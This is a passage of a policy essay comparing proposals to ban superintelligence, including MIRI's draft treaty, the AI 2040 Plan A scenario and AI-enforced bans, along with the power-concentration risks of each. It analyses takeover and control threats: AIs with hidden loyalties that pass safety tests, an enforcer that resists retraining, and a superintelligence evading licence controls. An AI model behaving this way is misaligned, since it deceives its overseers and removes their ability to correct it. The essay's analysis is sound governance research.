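Manheim's threat of later punishment could only reinforce a treaty that governments had already made. Two proposals describe in detail what such a treaty might contain, and both leave enforcement to human officials. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as building it remains too dangerous. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the team behind *AI 2027*, America and China slow AI down for about a decade and then build superintelligence.

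### What the MIRI agreement forbids

The draft agreement in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the signatories presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreement's limits is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to show that a developer broke a limit. The presumption avoids much of the trouble that Tegmark's gatekeeper would have in recognising "another superintelligence", but it treats some harmless projects as attempts to build one.

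The main limits apply to the total computation that goes into training.

| Training computation | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The limit for existing models is lower, presumably because so much computation has already gone into them. Even the higher limit is strict enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from scratch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the first took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The limits are only best guesses, and the team set them low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous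 abilities.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to check any of this. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing AI chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the few companies that make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of their visits.

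The chip limit is set to suit the training limits. Sixteen H100s, each running at its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would take about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. In practice they would take longer, because training seldom uses chips at full speed. But they could pass the 10²² threshold in about a week, so small violations might well go unnoticed.

### Limits on research

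Even under these limits, AI could become more capable if researchers found ways to do more with the same computation. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes compliance harder to verify. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments could look for it through interviews, informants and ordinary intelligence gathering. The team dislikes restricting research and hopes to keep the ban narrow, with exemptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

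The agreement is supposed to take effect before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research. It mainly controls the training of models, and much less their use. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone had already trained an AI that could do much of AI development, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive.

The MIRI draft dates from 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported reaching their warning levels for AI research done by AI. People still direct that work, so the condition may not have been met, but the agreement probably already needs some rules about what existing models may do. If copies of a model can carry out forbidden research, inspectors can no longer estimate how much of it is going on by counting human experts. The draft's definition of frontier methods also excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as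 better prompts, so an AI that rewrote its own instructions and tools might become more capable without breaking any training limit.

### Enforcement and the end of the ban

Only signatories could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Export controls would keep these chips and chip-making equipment from everyone else. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, the signatories would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. This could end in something like the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but the signatories would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation and how to settle disputes.

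The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single development project would then proceed cautiously under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. All this might take decades, and Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open to debate. The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would presumably judge whether the conditions had been met.

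### Plan A: slow down in the open

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* appeared on 9 July 2026 with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a "wish list". In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this by slowing research, making the laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

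The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, but not all use of AI in AI research. According to a third party's *Executive summary*, it has three stages:

1. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The whole world stops training new models, probably with inspectors checking that chips only run existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime called "total research transparency".

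In the third stage, frontier companies have to publish their algorithms. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the basic idea: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." A government that dislikes a method can raise it with the other parties, and they may agree to ban it. For larger training runs, the MIRI draft permits only the methods on its list, while Plan A lets researchers try something new until somebody objects. Plan A's approach should block harmless work less often, and regulators could judge an actual method instead of guessing what people might invent. But everyone else sees the method too, including any government with undeclared chips.

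Even under the limits, the scenario's economy is roughly doubling every year by the mid-2030s and only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A footnote to the scenario puts the growth in world output over the 2030s at about 200-fold, which works out at about 70 per cent a year, and says it would be higher without "severe limits on AI progress and robot production".

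Plan A's timetable also relies on AI systems that people do not yet fully trust. In 2033, companies come under pressure to train "truthseeking" AIs. In 2035, people make deals with misaligned AIs as a third line of defence, two years before methods for telling when an AI is lying become reliable. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, asks why the AIs of 2035 should keep their word, and whether they would stay in one form long enough for a promise to mean anything.

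In the scenario, lie detection works on people too, which is a major reason the deal holds. A government that wanted to cheat would need an excuse for not letting its officials take the test. Inspectors might then learn more by questioning a few ministers than by searching a country for hidden chips. A reliable lie detector would greatly help an enforcer, but people would still decide whom to question and how to act on the answers.

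Under Plan A, humanity hands control of the world to AI systems in 2040, so the plan does without a ruling AI only while the delay lasts. After the handover, the AIs would presumably be the ones to stop anyone who tried to start another round of self-improvement without permission. They would need a mandate for this, which would raise the same difficulties that Goertzel's Nanny had in choosing its successor. The advantage over the Nanny is that people would have had ten more years of alignment research and watched increasingly capable systems at work.

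### Plan S and the value of a hidden chip

The scenario also sketches alternatives. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes Plan B as sabotaging China, Plan C as spending part of America's lead on safety, and Plan D as racing at full speed. Plan S is stricter than Plan A because it halts development indefinitely.

One variant of Plan S would dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure. If existing chips and the supply chain were gone, a country that broke the ban might need a decade or more to build new infrastructure, and others would have plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI, so other countries would have less warning of a violation under their agreement.

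Dismantling the industry would also make any hidden chips more valuable. Suppose a government secretly keeps 100,000 H100s. Under Plan A, it would compete with legal projects that had far more computing power and equally good algorithms, so it would probably gain little. Under Plan S, it might own the most powerful AI cluster on Earth. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

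### When better algorithms defeat the threshold

Better algorithms gradually undermine any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Some advances are sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at that rate.

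As an illustration, suppose that training a dangerous AI today would take *C* FLOP, that the law allows at most *L*, and that the requirement falls *r*-fold a year. Dangerous training then becomes legal after

*t* = log(*C* / *L*) ÷ log(*r*)

years. If *C* is 10²⁸ and *L* is 10²⁴, the requirement has to fall 10,000-fold. This takes about 8.4 years at *r* = 3 and 5.1 years at *r* = 6. The table adds a slower rate, which matches the 44-fold fall in seven years that Ngo mentioned to Yudkowsky, and an invented rate for a world in which limits on research work well.

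| Yearly fall in the computation needed | If danger starts at 10²⁸ FLOP today | If it starts at 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (research limits work well) | 51 years | 25 years |
| 1.7-fold | 17 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |

The sixfold rate is an assumption, but not an absurd one. It means progress about 1.6 times as fast as at the threefold rate, and that speed-up lies between METR's two estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Those estimates concern benchmark scores rather than training efficiency, so they give only a rough idea of how AI-assisted research might affect *r*.

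Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold every year. This would work for a while, but the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. If that limit starts at 16 H100s and falls by a factor of three each year, it drops below two after two years and below one after three. Not long after that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and consider it morally undesirable.

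Slowing the research itself is the better response. In the illustration, cutting *r* from 3 to 1.2 makes the threshold last about fifty years instead of eight, whereas making the threshold ten times stricter at *r* = 3 adds only about two years. But ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. A researcher can work out a new training method on paper, then test it in runs small enough to need no approval. If people turn to a kind of AI that needs little computation from the start, the threshold may never cover the dangerous work.

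### The secret state project

A government would have the best chance of evading both limits. It could hide chips from the inspectors and order its own scientists to continue the forbidden research, and its intelligence agency would protect the project instead of reporting it. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects and countries that never join as the two main threats to their agreement.

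Better algorithms make this easier every year. If chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed and cost what they did in 2025, finishing a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP within a year would take about 800,000 H100s, costing around $25 billion. Satellites and customs records might well reveal a project of that size. If the compute required fell threefold each year (*r* = 3), the same result would take about 10,000 chips and $310 million after four years. Once the requirement fell to 10²⁴ FLOP, eighty chips costing about $2.5 million would be enough.

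A smaller project also has fewer people who could tell inspectors about it. If everyone who knows the secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it each year, the chance of a leak within a year is more than 99 per cent with 500 people and about 39 per cent with 50. A real government would choose people it trusted and punish those who talked, so the true chances could be much lower.

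Suspicion could destroy the agreement even if nobody was cheating. Scher and colleagues expect China and America each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A leader who thought a secret project was close to success would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence first. Plan A has the same weakness. Its *Executive summary* concedes that the pause cannot stop every covert project, and that the risk of one succeeding grows the longer the pause lasts.

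### Why this makes an AI enforcer attractive

People could probably do most of the enforcement for the first few years of a ban, because frontier training still needs large numbers of expensive chips made by a few companies. Enforcement gets harder later, when inspectors have to look for new ideas and small machines, which means reading vast amounts of research and code.

An AI could review far more of this material than human inspectors, and it might recognise a dangerous algorithm that they missed. Turchin and colleagues' "AI police" and *AI 2027*'s Consensus-1, which runs on the chips it controls, both build enforcement into the machines. Someone who expects thresholds to fail within a decade and alignment to take several decades may see this kind of enforcement as the only way to make a ban last.

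But better algorithms would be a problem for an AI enforcer too. It would be under pressure to improve itself to keep up, and once dangerous training could run on ordinary people's computers, it would have to monitor them, a step that Scher and colleagues reject. Governments could instead keep human officials in charge and use AI only to flag suspicious research, but that would not help much against a state that hid its research from both the officials and the AI.

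The case for handing enforcement to an AI is therefore weaker if limits on research succeed. If the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell 1.2-fold a year, human inspectors might have half a century before small machines became dangerous. Nobody has tried to hold AI research to that rate, so there is no good evidence about whether governments could.

### Where policy stood in December 2026

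Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence, though neither government supports one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, on 8 September 2026. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI drafted it, calls it the first such bill in the world in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The bill would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, and would let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building it.

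The British definition covers an AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A system with modest general abilities might meet this definition if it were good enough at hacking, while a brilliant scientific AI might not. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

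Burnham has since become more worried about self-improvement. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that it "has come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls for international agreement on four guardrails, none of which would ban self-improvement. They include independent checks on developers and the ability to notice when an AI is going wrong and step in. Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027.

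The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI, and a duty to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both went to committee. The House bill would stop the training of systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create a superintelligence, and this provision comes closest to a ban on self-improvement.

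Its threshold is ten times MIRI's upper limit, but the head of the new department would adjust it every year. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, the department would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²² within five years.

The definition of superintelligence has also varied. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Someone could argue that existing models already qualify. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

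A national ban would gain little time by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If America and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

Many other governments want more international control but have not asked for a ban. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could one day monitor a ban,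 but the call does not say what should happen after a threshold is crossed. Nine more countries signed later, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but America and China did not.

Neither of them had signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* described it. Companies that sign it agree to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that 18 heads of state and government supported the call by the time of a UN summit in Barbados. At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks.

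Separately, America and China are talking to each other about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the White House expected a first meeting by November. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments had already agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The MIRI team's staged plan begins with confidence-building and transparency measures of this sort. Its later stages would require both governments to admit inspectors to their data centres and stop training their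 most powerful models, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add even new guardrails.

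## Who would hold power under each proposal

Even a voluntary slowdown has provoked arguments about who would control it. When the heads of several leading American AI companies called for one in September 2026, Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller developer Cohere, asked whether "a handful of select, market-dominant AI companies" should set the rules for the world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, suspected that companies asking for government intervention wanted protection from competition, since they could slow down without anyone's approval. Amodei answered that the companies need at least a waiver from competition law, because an agreement to slow down together might count as collusion (Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports all three views). A ban that nobody could resist would give its enforcer far more power than these people were discussing.

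### The proposals compared

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to nine proposals.

| Proposal | What does it forbid? | Who enforces it? | Who can grant exceptions? | What ends it? | What if the mandate is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's Nanny | Technology that threatens its goals | A superhuman AI | The Nanny | A handover within 200 years | People can argue with the Nanny but cannot rewrite its goals |
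| Turchin's AI police | Self-improving AI and other dangers | A government using narrow AIs | That government | That government's decision | The operators can correct it |
| Yudkowsky's example of a GPU-melting swarm | More than one networked GPU | Machines designed by a laboratory's AI | Whoever controls the unlock | The unlock | Its makers can correct it if the AI lets them |
| Mutual sabotage (MAIM) | Bids for domination through AI | Rival states | Each state, by holding back | The threat stops being believable | States attack harmless projects or miss dangerous ones |
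| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Another superintelligence | A superintelligence | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody can change it |
| Salib's pact among AIs | AI better than the existing ones | The first AIs able to improve themselves | Those AIs | They learn to align their successors | People have no say |
| Consensus-1 | Breaches of a treaty, which in one story bans AI research | An AI that rival AIs designed together | Nobody, once it is running | The research ban ends after a year, but the rest continues | It resists new orders and retraining |
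| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and frontier research | Governments | Their officials | Governments judge that superintelligence would be safe | Governments can renegotiate |
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement | Governments | The parties together | A handover to AI in 2040 | The parties can renegotiate until then |

The last column depends largely on the fourth. People who can grant exceptions can usually also repair a bad mandate, but they might exempt themselves. If nobody has that power, nobody can abuse it, but a drafting mistake lasts as long as the enforcer does.

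### The concentration argument

A general objection to these bans has three steps:

1. To stop every violator, an enforcer must be stronger than every challenger.
2. An outside body could restrain whoever directs the enforcer, or grants exceptions, only if it could defeat the enforcer. By the first step, no such body exists.
3. The ban therefore gives that party supremacy for as long as it lasts.

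A banking regulator can close any bank in the country, but it has no army and a court can overrule it. The enforcer of a ban on self-improvement could be equally limited if the only violators were companies. But a superpower might run a secret project, and an enforcer that could reliably stop a superpower could probably overrule any court as well. The argument about the enforcer's power is therefore much stronger against a ban that must never fail than against one meant to stop most projects for a decade.

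MAIM and MIRI's draft agreement try to avoid having one enforcer that is stronger than all the others by letting each great power obstruct the rest. This makes enforcement weaker. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi doubts that the world is doing well on even the easier technical problems of such a standoff. Critch's pivotal process would also divide the work among many institutions.

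Other designs include a supreme enforcer but try to prevent the second step. No one directs the gatekeeper. Consensus-1 serves a bargain between rivals, so neither can turn it against the other. The Nanny has built-in inhibitions, including one against actions that a strong majority would oppose. In each case the check is inside the machine, and people have to trust that its builders got it right. Plan A relies more on outsiders, because companies must publish their research and any party can object to what it sees.

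The third step fails if the ban ends on time and its enforcer gives up power. Goertzel's 200-year limit and MIRI's exit conditions are meant to ensure this. Plan A only postpones the problem, because its governments hand their power to AI systems in 2040.

Turchin's AI police and Yudkowsky's swarm are the proposals most exposed to the argument. Turchin's proposal begins with a superpower gaining military dominance and sets no date for giving it up. A laboratory that performed a pivotal act might intend only to gain time for research, but its rivals would have to rely on that intention.

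### Ruling without supporters

The argument assumes that whoever directs the enforcer can get it to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in a country, including an established democracy, without the many supporters past rulers needed. An AI-enforced ban could worsen each of the three dangers they describe.

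Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Suppose a president orders a raid on an opponent's campaign office, claiming that its computers are training a forbidden model. If the inspectors were human, some would probably tell a journalist that they had found only ordinary laptops. AI inspectors loyal to the president would confiscate the laptops and write whatever report he wanted.

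A developer could also give an AI a hidden loyalty. The AI would pass its safety tests, enter service and later obey whoever it secretly served. An enforcer would be well suited to this because it would already have access to everyone's data centres and permission to shut them down. Several governments could formally share control of an enforcer that was actually loyal to one engineer.

The third danger is that a few senior people in a company or government might have exclusive access to superhuman skill in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. Ordinary competition offers some protection, since rivals usually obtain similar abilities within months. A ban deliberately removes that protection, and if it exempts the enforcer's owner, it legally forbids everyone else to catch up.

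Davidson and colleagues propose that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The rules and the audits suit an enforcer well. A rule could forbid it to act against courts, legislatures or political parties, and auditors from rival states could look for hidden loyalties before it started work. But the auditors would need AI good enough to examine the enforcer, and the ban might prevent anyone from building such AI.

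Sharing and independent supply fit a ban less easily, because both work by giving advanced AI to more people. One solution is to share the use of existing systems without letting anyone build new ones. For example, a court could use its own copy of the enforcer to review each shutdown. But if the original had a hidden loyalty, the copy would have it too. An AI from another developer would be safer, so a ban that left only one developer in business would make its enforcer harder to check.

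### Whether people or the AI would be in charge

A ban could cause lock-in if people used an AI to keep themselves in power indefinitely, or if the AI pursued its own goals and stopped anyone from interfering. Dividing control among several governments protects against a human dictator, but it may do nothing about an AI that none of them can control.

The main risk with Turchin's AI police, or with a swarm that obeyed its makers, is that people would lock in their own power. The gatekeeper would lock in an AI's power from the day it started, even if it worked perfectly. The Nanny would rule in much the same way but is supposed to step down. Under MIRI's draft agreement, people would hold power, with few AI systems to help them keep it.

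A weak enforcer doesn't entirely remove the danger from the AI itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI systems far below superintelligence can cause individuals and groups to lose some control. For example, inspectors who got used to approving whatever the AI police recommended would keep their legal authority but make few real decisions.

People who used AI to seize power might then lose that power to the AI. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that the leaders of such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take over, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people controlling it at the same time. The commenter therefore thought that a human takeover mostly reduces the chance of no takeover, rather than reducing that chance and the chance of an AI takeover equally.

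Aguirre, whom Tegmark credits with the idea of the gatekeeper, goes further in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it as a tool does, and that the first group to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all. By meaningful control he means that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks this is essentially unattainable with a superintelligence. People would be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even if it were perfectly aligned, they could not follow its thinking well enough to direct it. Competition would also push companies to delegate more and more to it.

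Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth the speed of the company. In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls the analogy "quite persuasive" and explains that multiple working weeks pass at the company while the executive sleeps. The staff may mean well, but they find ways to work around someone who is rarely available. With the same difference in speed, a council that reviewed its enforcer once a year would see it once in every fifty years of the enforcer's time.

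If Aguirre is right, the concentration argument is wrong about who would hold power under a superintelligent enforcer. The ban would still create a supreme power, but it would be the AI, and the company or government that built the AI would be as helpless as everyone else. That would make such an enforcer less attractive to an ambitious government, but no safer for the public.

Aguirre's argument about speed is more about who holds power than whether they use it well. A perfectly aligned gatekeeper might do exactly what its builders had hoped, but it would still make all the important decisions about its one task. Aguirre accepts that developers might be able to build a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually and with extreme care. He says this would require almost completely reversing current priorities and practices.

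The argument also applies much less to a limited enforcer. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the AI that could replace people entirely combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the top human level. Designers could leave one of these out. An AI that was very good at spotting dangerous code but could not act without permission would absorb less power and leave more with its operators, so the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe would matter more. Weakening the AI would therefore prevent a concentration of power only if someone also limited its operators.

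### The case for accepting a powerful enforcer

Supporters can reply that the alternative is worse. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology cannot be uninvented. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because others would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the glass.

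Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, far too many if each could destroy a city.

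A general defence would need both extremely effective policing within states and strong government above the state level. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software sorts the recordings, and human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

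The hypothesis supports a ban on self-improvement if small groups can eventually start a runaway process on cheap computers. It would then apply even more strongly than in the nuclear example, because the builders could cause destruction without intending it. For now, ordinary inspections of large data centres can address much of the danger. The freedom tag would also work less well against self-improvement than against bombs, because an officer could see someone writing code, but few officers could tell what the code would do.

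Bostrom argues that governments might act too late if they wait until the danger is clear. States can take decades to agree, and a surveillance system takes years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before the disaster. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused.

He also admits that better surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow an experiment that showed a better way. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some added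 risk of tyranny might be worth accepting anyway.

Nick Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident that it is false, and he leaves open whether the benefits of stronger policing outweigh the dangers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

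The hypothesis also gives little help in choosing an enforcer. Bostrom notes that, judged by the hypothesis alone, one dominant superpower that could impose a solution on everyone else would be satisfactory in theory. The hypothesis supports strong enforcement, but people who would have to live under that superpower might reasonably prefer a slower and less reliable treaty.

Another reply is that the race to build such systems could also concentrate power. Without a ban, the first developer to achieve runaway self-improvement might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would then have exclusive access to superhuman abilities, with no mandate, no expiry date and no partners to restrain it. If the race is very likely to end with one ruler, a ban could reduce the chance of tyranny even if it carried a substantial risk of capture.

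This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an uncontrolled race is the safe option for freedom. It is weaker if self-improvement is gradual, because developers who are only months apart might keep one another in check, and a ban with a single enforcer would end that balance. If Aguirre is right, the race may have no human winner. The reply also compares an AI-enforced ban only with an unrestricted race. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop the race without a supreme AI, so the danger of the race does not by itself show that an AI should enforce the ban.

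### How well the remedies work

Designers have several ways to reduce the danger from an enforcer and its owner.

**Approval by several parties** is the most useful safeguard. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that operates only if several independent stakeholders give permission, and that shows each official only the information they need. Existing hardware security could help enforce such a rule. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) describes AI chips that work only in approved places, connect only to approved chips, and stop after a certain amount of computation unless a "governor" renews their licence. If every renewal needed signatures from several governments, no single government could keep the enforcer running.

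The governor would still be very powerful. In an economy that relied on AI, whoever controlled licence renewals could shut down a bank or a hospital by refusing one. Requiring several signatures makes this harder, but the signatories might all agree to do it. America and China, for example, could check each other and still impose terms on everyone else. The signatories may also not be independent if they all take advice from the same AI, since a hidden loyalty in that AI could influence every signature.

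**A ban that binds the enforcer's owner** prevents the owner from pulling further ahead, which removes the most obvious reward for setting up a ban in bad faith. But it also freezes any lead the owner already has. If the owner's AI was the strongest in the world when the ban began, nobody could legally overtake it. Other parties would also have to inspect the owner's data centres, which they could do only if the owner let them in or they forced their way in. This remedy therefore needs approval by several parties to be worth much.

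**A narrow mandate** limits what the enforcer is supposed to do. Bostrom's case for surveillance supports policing only activities that a very large supermajority, including most people with power, strongly disapproves of. Mass murder clearly qualifies, but AI research does not, since powerful companies do it openly and governments have declined to ban it. Bostrom's argument for global governance covers AI research better, because he includes regulating races to develop technologies that might be black balls.

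The enforcer's abilities also matter more than its mandate, because a system that can search for forbidden code could be instructed to search for dissidents instead. A system that could only refuse computing time would be safer, because it could not read messages or arrest anyone.

**An expiry date** answers the third step of the concentration argument most directly, because it limits how long the supremacy lasts. It works only if the enforcer or its owner gives up power when the date arrives. Running the enforcer on chips with expiring licences would help, because a limited enforcer would stop unless the signatories renewed the licences, and nobody would have to defeat it. A superintelligence might find other chips or persuade someone to renew the licences.

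If the ban has a fixed end date, everyone also knows when to prepare. Companies could spend its last years collecting chips and working out algorithms on paper, so the race would resume at once and move faster than before. The parties could vote on a renewal, but the outcome might depend on what happens if they cannot agree. If the ban then lapses, one party that wants to race can block its renewal, and if it continues, one party that profits from it can keep it in force for ever.

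**A right to amend** deals best with an honest mistake in the mandate, but it works only if the enforcer accepts the amendment. Gans mentions a model in which an AI may let its owner keep an off switch because their interests match and the AI understands that the owner sometimes knows something it doesn't. This is encouraging while people still know things the AI doesn't, but an enforcer far more intelligent than its overseers might conclude that they seldom do, and regard an amendment as interference. Human enforcers may also resist a change in the law, but other people can dismiss them.

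### Any power to change the ban can be captured

These remedies share a weakness. The power to revise or end a ban lets people correct a bad mandate, but an attacker who gains that power can weaken the ban, turn it against opponents or exempt himself.

In an invented example, five governments each hold a key to the mandate. An attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each one. If the mandate contains a serious mistake, each government has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing to correct it.

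| Keys needed to change the mandate | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that a necessary correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Three keys look like a sensible compromise here, but the best number depends on which danger is greater. Drafters should require more keys if they are confident in their mandate and fewer if they know they are guessing, as MIRI's team says it is with its compute limits. If the governments' failures are linked, for example because they all use the same AI adviser, the risk of capture could be much closer to 10 per cent even when all five keys are required.

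Combining the remedies can make a ban easier to capture. A ban might have an amendment procedure, a vote on renewal, an emergency override and a process for granting exemptions. If each could change the ban on its own, an attacker would need to capture only one. If each of the four had an independent 1 per cent chance of being captured per decade, the chance of at least one being captured within a century would be about 33 per cent. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring more than one procedure for the most dangerous changes, but that would also delay honest reformers.

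They could also set different requirements for different changes. It seems reasonable to let any one government pause a raid but require four to exempt a project from the ban. The right to pause a raid would protect a falsely accused company, but a government with a secret project could also use it to keep inspectors away until it had moved its chips. The pause would therefore have to be short, and another body would have to decide what happened next.

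If the ban were made impossible to change, an attacker would target the people writing the mandate. Anyone who gained control of them before the launch would control a rule that nobody could later correct.
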